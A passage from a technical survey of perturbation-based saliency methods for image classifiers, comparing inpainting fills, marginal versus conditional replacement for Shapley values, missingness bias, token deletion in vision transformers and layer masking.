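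They first checked the inpainter on 334 test scans with masses and 778 healthy ones. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a scan with a mass higher than a healthy one, was 0.89 on the originals. Repainting healthy tissue left it almost unchanged at 0.88, while repainting the masses lowered it to 0.83. Other studies of inpainted maps would benefit from a similar check, because repainting healthy tissue shows how much the repainting itself disturbs the classifier.

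The second comparison is less reassuring than Major and colleagues suggest. If the classifier relies only on masses, removing them should make the AUC fall towards 0.5. An AUC of 0.83 means either that traces of the masses remained after the repainting or that the classifier uses other differences between the two groups of scans.

The finished maps covered about 2% of the breast, compared with 10% to 50% for a gradient map and a class activation map (a picture of where the last filters of the network respond). They often marked the rim of a mass, which helps to identify it. They were also closer than the other maps to the masses that experts had outlined, but the centres were still 137 pixels apart on average, in images only 448 pixels wide. When Major and colleagues dropped the penalties for large and ragged regions, the distance rose to 163 pixels, about the same as for the gradient map.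 They did not test a blur or noise, which they considered unsuitable for medical images, so the experiment can't show how much the inpainter contributed.

### LaMa and the rose hips

An inpainter with narrow filters has trouble with wide holes, because a filter in the middle of the hole reaches no visible pixels. LaMa, a network from 2021, avoids this problem by using Fourier convolutions. These convert the image into a sum of waves that span its full width, adjust the waves and convert the result back, so even the early layers use information from the entire image. This helps with repeating patterns such as fences and windows.

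In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) use the inpainting model LaMa to fill the hidden regions in LIME. Their motivating example is a photograph of a band-aid in which ordinary LIME does not rank the band-aid first. LIME ranked it first with LaMa, but not with any of the eight simple fills they tried, which included black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels.

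However, LaMa could fill a hole so well that it restored the object that was supposed to be hidden. In a photograph of three rose hips, the superpixels covered almost all of the fruit but left thin remnants at the border. LaMa extended these remnants into the hole and recreated the rose hips. The altered image closely resembled the original and the classifier's confidence stayed high, so the rose hips would have looked unimportant.

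An inpainter that restores the hidden object makes the map understate the region's importance, as a pasted patch does when it happens to contain another dog, but the effect is larger. If removing a dog's face lowers the class score by 0.8 and the inpainter restores the face in seven fills out of ten, the face gets an average importance of 0.24. Averaging over more fills does not correct this, and with only one fill the importance is either 0 or 0.8, depending on whether that fill restores the face.

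Lindl and colleagues therefore widen every mask by a few pixels, so that the remnants disappear too. With 8 extra pixels, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. However, the wider masks also hide parts of the neighbouring superpixels. The mask for a superpixel of 30 by 30 pixels grows in area by 44% with 3 extra pixels on each side and by 135% with 8.

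They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 10,000 photographs and 50,000 altered copies. The FID compares statistics of a network's internal responses to two sets of images and is zero when the statistics match.

| Fill | FID |
|---|---|
| Mean colour of each superpixel | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 |
| LaMa | 6.7 |

Measured by FID, DeepFill's copies were less realistic than copies filled with flat colours, which weakens the assumption that any inpainter keeps an image close to the training data. LaMa did much better. But the altered copies came from the same 10,000 photographs, so an inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would get an FID of nearly zero. A low FID therefore doesn't show whether an inpainter removed the objects convincingly or restored them.

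The maps improved only slightly. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric, where lower is better, was −1.625 for ordinary LIME, −1.766 for LaMa without widening and −1.816 for LaMa with 3 extra pixels. The 8 extra pixels that worked best for the rose hips photograph gave an average of −1.692, the worst of the four widths. The differences are also small compared with the variation between photographs, where the middle half of the values spans more than 1.

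LaMa made the rankings of superpixels slightly less repeatable. Over ten runs per photograph, their agreement was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that DeepFill made LIME more repeatable. The two studies used different measures, numbers of copies and ordinary fills, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The earlier study's ordinary fill was one grey for everything, while the later study used the mean colour of each superpixel. Lindl and colleagues point out that the inpainted content of a superpixel changes with which others are hidden, whereas its mean colour never changes.

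### Diffusion models and the missing seals

A diffusion model starts with random noise in the hole and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the surroundings and usually by a written description. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion to study a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They chose it after comparing four inpainters by eye, because LaMa and one of the newer diffusion models often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills. Their method edits whole objects rather than drawing a saliency map, but it tests the same kind of replacement.

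The detector found at least one seal in 44 of the 76 test images, counting only detections with confidence above 0.40. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues replaced the seals with ice or water, it found none in 36 of the 44, and the average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. They describe 0.108 as the average for the eight images that still had a detection, but that is below the 0.40 threshold, so it must be the average over all 44, with lost detections counted as zero. The average for the eight would then be about 0.59, nearly as high as before. In those images, either some seals survived the edit or the detector was responding to something the inpainter had put in their place.

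They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals and not on the scenery. Removing a seal would probably end the detection whatever filled the gap, even a grey box, so the removals are weak evidence for this conclusion. Their background swaps are stronger evidence. They pasted the seals onto 15 new backgrounds, from deserts to offices, and the detector lost them in only 42 of 660 images, or 6.4%. It lost them most often on beaches, in 31.8% of cases.

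### Too much removed, too much added

In the seal study, a fill could do several things other than hide the chosen region. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to turn the seals into boats. In 24 of the 44 images, it removed the seals but painted no boat. In the other 20 it painted a plausible boat, but the detector still reported seals in half of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the detector confuses boats with seals. That may be right, but Stable Diffusion painted the boats inside seal-shaped holes, so they may have looked more like seals than real boats do. The detector also found nothing in one edit but made a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in another that looked almost the same.

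In another image, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in a second seal nearby. The edit had changed the context of an object outside the mask. A mask that is too large affects a neighbouring object more directly by deleting part of it, and the score for the hidden region then includes the effect of both deletions.

An inpainter also fills holes with whatever was common in its training images. Major and colleagues used this property by training theirs only on healthy scans. It becomes a disadvantage when a scan contains something unusual but harmless, such as a scar, because the inpainter will tend to replace it with typical tissue and the map will show how that change affects the classifier's output. LaMa was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so its training data may have included few close-ups of the objects in ImageNet. Stable Diffusion's fill also depends on a text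 prompt, which in the seal study specified a natural background without seams.

Averaging over many fills would at least show how much depends on chance, but few of these studies do it. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged ten fills for each patch. LaMa always returns the same fill for the same image and mask, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the random seed to make their results reproducible. Chang and colleagues found that the VAE's average prediction worked better than random samples from it.

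### What the fills cost

| Method | Fill | Time for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Local Gaussian, 10 fills per patch | 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the classifier |
| FIDO | GAN | About 1 minute |
| Sliding patch of Agarwal and Nguyen | DeepFill | About 15 minutes for the fills (4,356 at 0.2 seconds) |
| LIME | Mean colour | 4.4 seconds |
| LIME | DeepFill | 8.7 to 9.2 seconds |
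| LIME | LaMa | 12.1 to 12.6 seconds |
| LIME, hypothetical | Stable Diffusion | About 50 minutes for the fills (1,000 at 3 seconds) |

Lindl and colleagues measured the three LIME times on the same modern graphics card, so these times are safe to compare. The other rows come from different hardware and years. The last row is the shortest editing time in the seal study multiplied by 1,000 copies. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend reserving diffusion fills for special cases, such as checking a model before its release or investigating a failure. LIME with LaMa takes nearly three times as long as ordinary LIME, which is acceptable for most purposes.

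### Whether a better outline means a truer map

Several of these studies judge a map by how well it matches the object. As with the pointing game, this is reasonable only if the classifier relies on the object. In a photograph of a balloon, Zintgraf and colleagues found that AlexNet seemed to depend more on the sky than two later networks did. If so, a map that marks the sky is correct for AlexNet but would score worse on localisation. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the FIDO map marked part of the net around the fish. The classifier gave "tench" a probability of 0.233 for the full photograph and 0.736 after the GAN had repainted everything outside the marked pixels. The net probably mattered, but the repainting may also have raised the probability.

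A map can match the object without using any information about the classifier. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, a centred box covering half the image had a localisation error of 46.9%, lower than that of five of the six versions of FIDO.

Inpainting also shifts saliency towards the object. If a patch hides part of the sky, the inpainter continues the sky across the hole and the class probability barely changes. Every piece of sky then looks unimportant, even if the classifier would fail without any sky. Agarwal and Nguyen found that a patch of 53 by 53 pixels outside the object's box changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. They attribute the larger change to the grey patch's unnatural look. That is probably part of the reason, but inpainting would also reduce the change by restoring background that the classifier uses.

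Replacing the whole background at once can separate the two explanations, because it leaves no sky for the generative model to continue. The seal detector passed this test in most scenes, so a map that highlights only the seals would be roughly right for it. Formby and colleagues found that the ordinary ImageNet classifier did worse when they moved the objects to other scenes, so a map that outlines only the object may well leave out part of what such a classifier uses.

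## Whether the replacement should fit the rest of the image

Inpainting makes each piece of sky look unimportant as long as the rest of the sky is visible. Researchers disagree about whether the replacement should depend on the visible part of the image in this way. Some accept the result because the hidden piece added nothing that the visible sky didn't already provide. Others consider it a mistake because the classifier did use those pixels.

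Let x_V be the visible pixels, x_H the hidden ones and h the values that replace them. Both sides define the score of a partly hidden image as an average over h:

marginal: E[ f(x_V, h) ], with h drawn from p(x_H)

conditional: E[ f(x_V, h) ], with h drawn from p(x_H | x_V)

The marginal distribution p(x_H) describes how often each possible content of the hidden region occurs there across all images. The conditional distribution p(x_H | x_V) describes how often it occurs among images with exactly this visible part. The importance of the hidden region is f(x) minus the average output over the replacements. Patches from random photographs approximate the marginal version, and inpainting approximates the conditional one. Chang and colleagues favor the conditional version because blur and noise ignore the relationships between parts of an image. A flat box counts as a marginal replacement whose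 distribution contains only one value. A blur fits neither formula because it uses the hidden content.

### Two headlights

Suppose a set of photographs shows cars from the front, with both headlights on in half of them and both off in the other half. A model gives a score of 1 if the left light is on and 0 if it is off, and ignores the right light. In the image being explained, both lights are on. Except for the cars, this example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019).

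When the left light is hidden, a marginal replacement ignores the right light, so the left light is on half the time. The average score is 0.5, which gives the left light an importance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A conditional replacement has to match the visible right light, so the left light is always on. The score stays at 1 and the importance is 0. Hiding the right light doesn't change the score with either replacement.

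The Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over all orders of appearance, requires the score for every combination of visible regions:

| Visible | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither light | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left only | 1 | 1 |
| Right only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both lights | 1 | 1 |

With conditional replacement, the left light adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it appears first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it appears second, an average of 0.25. The right light adds the same amounts, so it also gets 0.25. With marginal replacement, the left light adds 0.5 in either order and the right light adds 0, so their values are 0.5 and 0.

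The conditional Shapley value therefore gives half the credit to a region that the model does not use. The marginal value avoids this, but only by testing the model on cars with one light on, which never occur in the data.

### The causal argument for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a feature of the real object and the number that the model receives. On the car, one switch controls both lights, so anyone who sees one light knows the state of the other. In the computer, a researcher can change the left number and leave the right one alone. Only these numbers cause the output, so measuring their effect means setting some of them by hand and letting the rest vary as usual:

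E[ f | do(x_V) ] = E[ f(x_V, h) ], with h drawn from p(x_H)

The "do" marks values that someone has set rather than observed. The right side is the marginal formula, which requires no knowledge of what causes what on the car. The hidden pixels keep their usual relations to one another and lose only their link to the visible part, so the whole fill should come from a single photograph.

The argument was partly a response to SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. The 2017 paper that introduced it defined the score with conditional averages, but the software approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that later attempts to improve the approximation were a mistake.

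Shapley values give zero to any player who contributes nothing. Their example also seems to contradict this basic property, but they explain that it applies to the table of scores, not to the model. The right light does contribute in the conditional column, where revealing it first raises the score from 0.5 to 1.

They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took the correct importance of an input to be its weight times its distance from the mean. The marginal values came closer, but the marginal formula gives exactly this product for a linear model, so almost no other outcome was possible. The test measures how far the two versions diverge, but it can't establish which one is right.

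### The argument for plausible images

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal replacement evaluates the model on inputs it was not trained for. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can actually occur, a small subset of all possible combinations of values.

Suppose the headlight model also adds 10 to its score whenever the left light is on and the right one is off. This never happens in the data, so the scores of all real photographs stay the same. If the right light is hidden with a marginal replacement, the score is 1 half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 6, so the right light gets an importance of −5. A conditional replacement still gives it 0. In general, two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional values, but their marginal values can differ.

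The −5 is still a fact about the model. If the right bulb fails while the left light is on, the score will rise to 11, and someone testing the system would want to know that. The objection is more convincing for images that no camera will ever take, such as a dog with a square of beach in place of its face.

Frye and colleagues applied the same reasoning to discrimination. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. They conclude that the marginal values hid the dependence on sex. It seems fairer to say that the marginal and conditional values measured different things, because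 the network had stopped using the entry for sex but could still get much the same information from related entries.

Another of their tests used synthetic data with 20 measurements per case. Normally all 20 share an underlying value of 0 or 1, but in 1% of cases the first five take the opposite value. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if it ranked those five measurements highest. Explanations using marginal replacement were wrong about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most, while those using conditional replacement were wrong far less often. Marginal replacement mixes values from two cases, which creates new disagreements, so the detector responded to outliers that the replacement had produced. This is good evidence that marginal replacement can mislead, although the test defines "correct"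 by how the data were generated, not by how the detector worked.

On handwritten digits, they judged by eye that their conditional maps traced the pen strokes more clearly than the marginal ones, which were fainter and more spread out.

Nobody knows the true conditional distribution for images, so researchers have to estimate it. Besides generating fills with a variational autoencoder, Frye and colleagues trained a second network g to predict the classifier's average score directly from the visible pixels. Its training minimises

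E[ (f(x) − g(x_V))² ]

The best possible g is the conditional average, so this method requires no painted image. On the digits, the error was 0.012 for the second network, 0.026 for the autoencoder and 0.045 for marginal replacement. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so marginal replacement could not have had the lowest error. The second network also needed about ten times fewer evaluations than the autoencoder, but each new classifier needs its own second network, and that network's mistakes end up in the map.

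Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold", but the labels are not always used consistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them a source of controversy. It lists the work of Frye and colleagues as interventional, as do Sarpong and Commey, although that work uses the conditional formula. It is therefore safer to check the formula than the label.

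### Removal-based explanations

Covert and colleagues use the term "removal-based explanations" for all methods that simulate hiding part of an input. They describe each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Any combination is possible. The dispute over whether the replacement should fit the rest of the image concerns only the first choice. The methods below all measure the prediction, so they differ only in how they remove features and summarise the results.

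| Method | Removal | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Zeros | Effect of hiding one region |
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Conditional samples | Effect of hiding one region |
| RISE | Zeros | Mean score while the region is visible |
| Mask search of Fong and Vedaldi | Blur | A region whose removal gives a low score |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | A region that gives a high score |
| FIDO | Generative model | A region that gives a high score |
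| SHAP | Marginal or conditional samples | Shapley value |

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, which they argue is the only kind consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the headlights example, suppose the model's score is the probability that the car's lights are on. Anyone who sees the right light on should put this probability at 1, but marginal replacement gives 0.5, as if the right light were hidden too. The argument is strong if the score of a partly hidden image should represent a belief based on the visible part. Janzing and colleagues want to measure the effect of changing the inputs, which does not have to be a belief, so the axioms don't refute their position.

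Conditional removal also links a region's importance to the information it carries about the class. If a classifier outputs the true probability of each class, its conditional average is p(c | x_V), the true probability of class c given the visible pixels. A region's importance then depends only on how well it predicts the class, not on the classifier. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations of inputs and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of these models. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original model. The link is weaker for a poor classifier.

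### When a single patch is biased

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat a sliding patch as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single combination, the one that hides only the patch. They call this estimate unbiased if the content under the patch is independent of the content outside it, and biased otherwise. For the left headlight, a marginal patch gives 0.5, while the conditional Shapley value is 0.25. Regions of a photograph are rarely independent, so most occlusion maps would be biased by this criterion.

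Even when regions are independent, the score drop from hiding one can differ from its Shapley value. Suppose each headlight is on half the time, independently of the other, and the score is 1 only if both are on. For an image with both on, the average score is 0.25 with neither light visible, 0.5 with one visible and 1 with both. Hiding one light lowers the average score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but its Shapley value is ½ · (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same numbers here, so the difference comes entirely from the interaction between the lights. If the regions are independent and their effects add up, the drop from hiding a patch equals its Shapley value.

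### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to understand, with marginal replacement suited to studying the model and conditional replacement to studying the data.

Chen and colleagues' example for explaining the model is a bank that refuses loans. An applicant wants to know what to change, so only the inputs that the bank's model uses matter. On data from a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and set up to ten of them to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in their type of model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. But the test matches the applicant's problem, at least if they can change one feature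 without affecting the others.

Their example for the data is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. When several genes vary together, a sparse linear model tends to give weight to only one, which may be the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Training a different linear model that spreads its weights across such groups had a similar effect and took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

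Conditional replacements, which fit the rest of the input, can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths within five years, but it still received credit. Such credit can help uncover a model's indirect dependence on something like sex or race, but it would mislead anyone who took the importance values as a list of the model's inputs.

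*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option that accounts for real-world causes. If one feature causes another, setting the first also changes the second. In the paper's linear example, the result equals the marginal value when two features share a cause, and the conditional value when each influences the other. The headlights share a switch, so they would get the marginal values. Most regions of a photograph probably also share causes, such as the same object or lighting, although some regions affect others, as when a tree casts a shadow.

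Marginal replacement suits saliency maps meant to show what the model computes. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner, and scans from that hospital also have a recognisable grain. Filling the corner from random scans usually removes the stamp, so the score falls and the map shows the shortcut. A good conditional fill would use the grain to restore the stamp, and the map would not show it.

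Conditional replacement is suited to finding what information the image holds for the prediction. For example, a botanist studying a leaf disease may want to find every spot that indicates it, regardless of which one the classifier uses. Hiding one spot at a time won't work if the spots always occur together, because each gets an importance of 0, like the left headlight. The botanist has to average over combinations of spots or show each spot alone.

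Whether the replacement fits the rest of the image makes no difference when the regions are independent of each other. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest describing the input by independent factors instead of regions. For a photograph these might be pose, lighting and colour, but the result would then rank those factors and no longer show which parts of the image matter.

A researcher can also make both maps and compare them. If a region matters under marginal replacement but not under conditional replacement, the classifier may be using content there that can be inferred from the surroundings. The difference could also arise because the pasted content itself affected the classifier's output.

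## When the model reacts to the gap itself

Missingness bias occurs when the look of the hidden regions pushes a model's predictions towards particular classes. For example, Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier labelled greyed-out photographs as jigsaw puzzles and mazes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect and compared two kinds of network in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

The two models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the square's position. Its attention layers then combine information from all the tokens.

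Jain and colleagues removed squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, a few at a time. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, which needed no replacement. In a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. ViT-S's prediction stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug", a similar animal.

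### Measuring the bias from the predicted classes

One altered photograph can't show a systematic shift, so the measure uses the predictions for a whole set of images. Let p_k be the share of images for which class k gets the highest score. The class entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy of the predicted classes is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes and zero when every image gets the same label. Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 images, 25 from each of four classes. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If black squares change the predictions to 70 "maze" labels and 10 of each other class, it falls to 0.94.

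With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly across classes. Because random guessing would also produce an even spread, Jain and colleagues also checked how often the prediction changed and how close in meaning the new class was to the old one. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image had been removed, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

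An average colour, random colours and random pixels caused much the same bias as black. Blurring caused less bias but left some of the content visible. Very large patches also caused less bias, which fits the crossword explanation. The bias is therefore probably worse for methods that hide many scattered regions, such as LIME and RISE, than for methods that slide a single patch across the image.

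Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare the predictions before and after hiding in a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

bias = Σ_k p′_k ln(p′_k / p_k)

where p_k is the share of class k on the untouched images and p′_k its share on the altered ones. The divergence is zero when the shares match. In the example with the mazes it is 0.45.

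Both measures miss changes that cancel out. If the black squares turn ten dogs into cats and ten cats into dogs, the shares stay the same and the measured bias is zero. The measures can also indicate bias where there is none, which is a more serious error for medical images. Suppose half the scans in a set show a tumour that fits inside one patch, and a perfect classifier labels a scan "tumour" exactly when the tumour is visible. Hiding each patch with a probability of ½ lowers the share of "tumour" from 50% to 25%. The divergence is then 0.13, although the classifier's labels changed only because tumours were hidden.

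### The effect on LIME

A reaction to the pattern of gaps can affect every score that LIME produces. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the regions ranked most important. These overlapped barely more than the regions in random explanations did. ViT-S gave the same explanation every time, but only because its tokens were deleted, which left no fill colour to change.

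They then removed the highest-ranked squares and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They tested each network with four rankings. One was its own, one came from a copy trained from a different random start, one came from the other architecture, and one was random. For ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. That could mean the rankings were poor, or that the black squares in the test changed the predictions wherever they were placed. The masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search method did no better than random in this test either.

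For ViT-S, its own ranking changed the predictions fastest, followed by that of its separately trained copy. The other two had little effect.

### Dropping tokens

An attention layer can take any number of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. To hide a region, the researcher converts the image to tokens, deletes those that cover the region, and passes on the rest with their original position codes. If a region covers only part of a token's square, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, so hiding an irregular region removes slightly more of the image than intended.

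Some of the advantage comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the squares for ViT-S as well, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

Deletion still has something like a fill in it. An attention step computes a weighted average Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is the content of token i and the weights a_i add up to 1. If token k is missing, the remaining weights are divided by 1 − a_k so that they add up to 1 again:

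output without k = Σ_{i≠k} a_i v_i / (1 − a_k)

Within one attention step, deleting a token gives exactly the same result as replacing its content v_k with the weighted average of the other tokens. For example, three tokens with contents 10, 20 and 40 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of 19. Deleting the third token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives 11 / 0.8 = 13.75. Keeping the token but changing its content from 40 to 13.75 gives the same output. This replacement has no colour of its own and no visible edge, which is probably why it does so little damage.

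A more practical objection is that the network can still detect the shape of the hole. Deletion removes the hole's colour, but the remaining tokens carry their position codes, so deleting a sunglasses-shaped region leaves a sunglasses-shaped gap in the positions. The even spread of ViT-S's predictions suggests that scattered gaps don't distort them much, but scattered squares don't have the outline of any object. A better test would delete the tokens under whole objects and check whether the network still predicts the class more often than the background alone allows.

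In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of an image's 196 tokens in turn, instead of sliding a patch over the image, and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the largest fall outside the box people drew around the object by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box.

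The three transformers tested had the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for ordinary training with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE first learn from images without labels, MAE by reconstructing missing parts. Some of the highest ratios came from photographs with watermarks, where the tokens over the watermark mattered more than the object.

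A high ratio doesn't always mean that the network relies on the wrong thing. A small object has many more tokens outside its box than inside, so the largest value outside is likely to be higher by chance. Kang and colleagues also found boxes that covered only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. Because they delete one token at a time, evidence that appears twice, like the two goldfish, looks unimportant.

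### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted something like token deletion for networks that need a complete grid. Their method, layer masking, leaves the learned weights alone but changes how each layer handles the hidden region:

1. Set the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a narrow strip just inside the hole with the average of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards until the strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
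3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask, counting an output position as visible if its filter touched at least one visible input.
5. Repeat at the next layer, and average only over the visible positions at the end.

The strip in step 2 prevents a sharp jump at the border, which would set off the network's edge detectors. It accounts for most of the benefit. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over several ways of choosing the regions, was 0.440 with grey, 0.450 with layer masking but no strip, and 0.560 with the full method. The replacement therefore still affects the result, although it is now only a few values wide and inside the network.

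Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried the partial convolutions that Major and colleagues used in their inpainter. When the hidden regions were random squares, partial convolutions did worse than plain grey, because they give extra weight to the edges of the hole and the classifier was not trained with that weighting.

The table shows results for random squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each number is the area under a curve, roughly the average over all amounts of hiding. The "augmented" network is a ResNet-50 whose training included randomly altered images, some with grey areas.

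| Method | Accuracy, ordinary network | Class entropy, ordinary network | Accuracy, augmented network | Class entropy, augmented network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 2.57 | 0.651 | 5.74 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 3.29 | 0.723 | 5.86 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 5.65 | 0.605 | 5.55 |

Thirteen equally common classes would produce an entropy of 2.57, and about 285 would produce 5.65. Layer masking therefore removes most of the ordinary network's bias towards a few classes. With half the squares hidden, the network still classified over 70% of the photographs correctly.

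Layer masking also improved LIME on 512 photographs. Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 squares that each explanation ranked highest, about a tenth of the image. Accuracy fell to 0.609 for explanations made with grey and to 0.334 for those made with layer masking. They used grey to test both kinds of explanation, so layer masking had no obvious advantage.

Plain grey works better than layer masking on the augmented network, and also on EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose training also included grey areas. Layer masking is therefore suited to networks trained without blank regions, and a researcher should find out how a network was trained before using layer masking on it.

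The shape of the hole can also reveal the object's class. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered each object exactly to its outline and measured accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. This keeps the size of the hidden area the same but destroys the outline.

Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the exact outline and the highest with the broken one. The paper presents this larger gap as evidence that layer masking leaks less of the shape, but the gap is weak evidence by itself, because the broken mask uncovers parts of the object and layer masking is better at using whatever is visible. The low accuracy with the exact outline is more convincing. With a black or grey fill, the network could still recognise many pairs of sunglasses and obelisks from the shape of the hole, partly because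 the fill was close to the object's real colour.

The fill's colour and shape can mislead in the other direction too. When black fill covered a prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse". The score for the original class then drops by more than the bird's absence alone would explain.

### Training the model on masked images

Inpainting is meant to make the altered image look normal to the network. The opposite approach is to train the network on images with blank regions, so that these become normal to it. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out. Its predictions became much more stable, and LIME explanations made for the retrained network clearly beat random ones. Retraining ViT-S with deleted tokens changed little, which suggests that it could already handle missing tokens. Sridhar and colleagues list Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021)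 among the methods that train models on altered inputs. Researchers also use retraining to score saliency maps.

Retraining produces a different network, and Jain and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a finding about the new network might not hold for the old one. Their results support this concern. For ViT-S, the ranking from a copy with the same architecture and training but a different random start worked less well than the network's own. If a different random start can change the explanation, a different training procedure could easily change it more.

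Retraining also changes what the map measures. A network trained on randomly masked images learns, at best, to output the probability of the class given the visible pixels, which is the conditional score from the dispute over replacements. For example, the original car model relies only on the left headlight. If retraining often hides that light, the model will learn to use the right one as a backup. Hiding the left light then no longer lowers the score, so the new map gives it an importance of zero, which is correct for the retrained model but wrong for the original.

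This objection doesn't apply if the network in use was trained this way from the start, as the augmented ResNet-50 was, because there is then no substitute. Common training recipes already blank out random areas to improve accuracy. For such a network, a box in the colour used during training is probably reasonable. But training on grey doesn't make every fill safe. The augmented network did worse with black than with grey, and for some classes, such as sunglasses, it still seemed to use the shape of the hole.

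### Weighting each altered image by how normal it looks

Another repair keeps the network and the fill but gives less weight to altered images that look strange. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, train a second network to compare an image with the typical features of each class. Let h(x) be the similarity to the closest class. The normality score of an altered image x′ is

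s = [h(x′) − h(grey)] / [h(x) − h(grey)]

where "grey" is a completely grey image. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, so the original photograph scores 1 and the grey image 0.

In RISE, they multiply each mask's class probability by s before averaging the masks. A strange image that gets a high probability then counts for less, which is sensible. In the sliding patch, the same multiplication has an odd effect:

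importance = f(x) − s · f(x′)

Suppose a grey patch on an empty lawn leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.9 but lowers the normality score to 0.6. The weighted probability is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the lawn gets an importance of 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, even though covering it didn't change the probability of "dog". The lawn is rated important only because the patch looks unusual, which is the error the weighting was supposed to prevent.

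The score also doesn't separate how normal an image is from how recognisable its contents are. A photograph of an empty lawn is normal but may not resemble any class, so it can score low. Covering the dog lowers s for the same reason, so the dog's importance rises both because its probability falls and because the multiplier falls.

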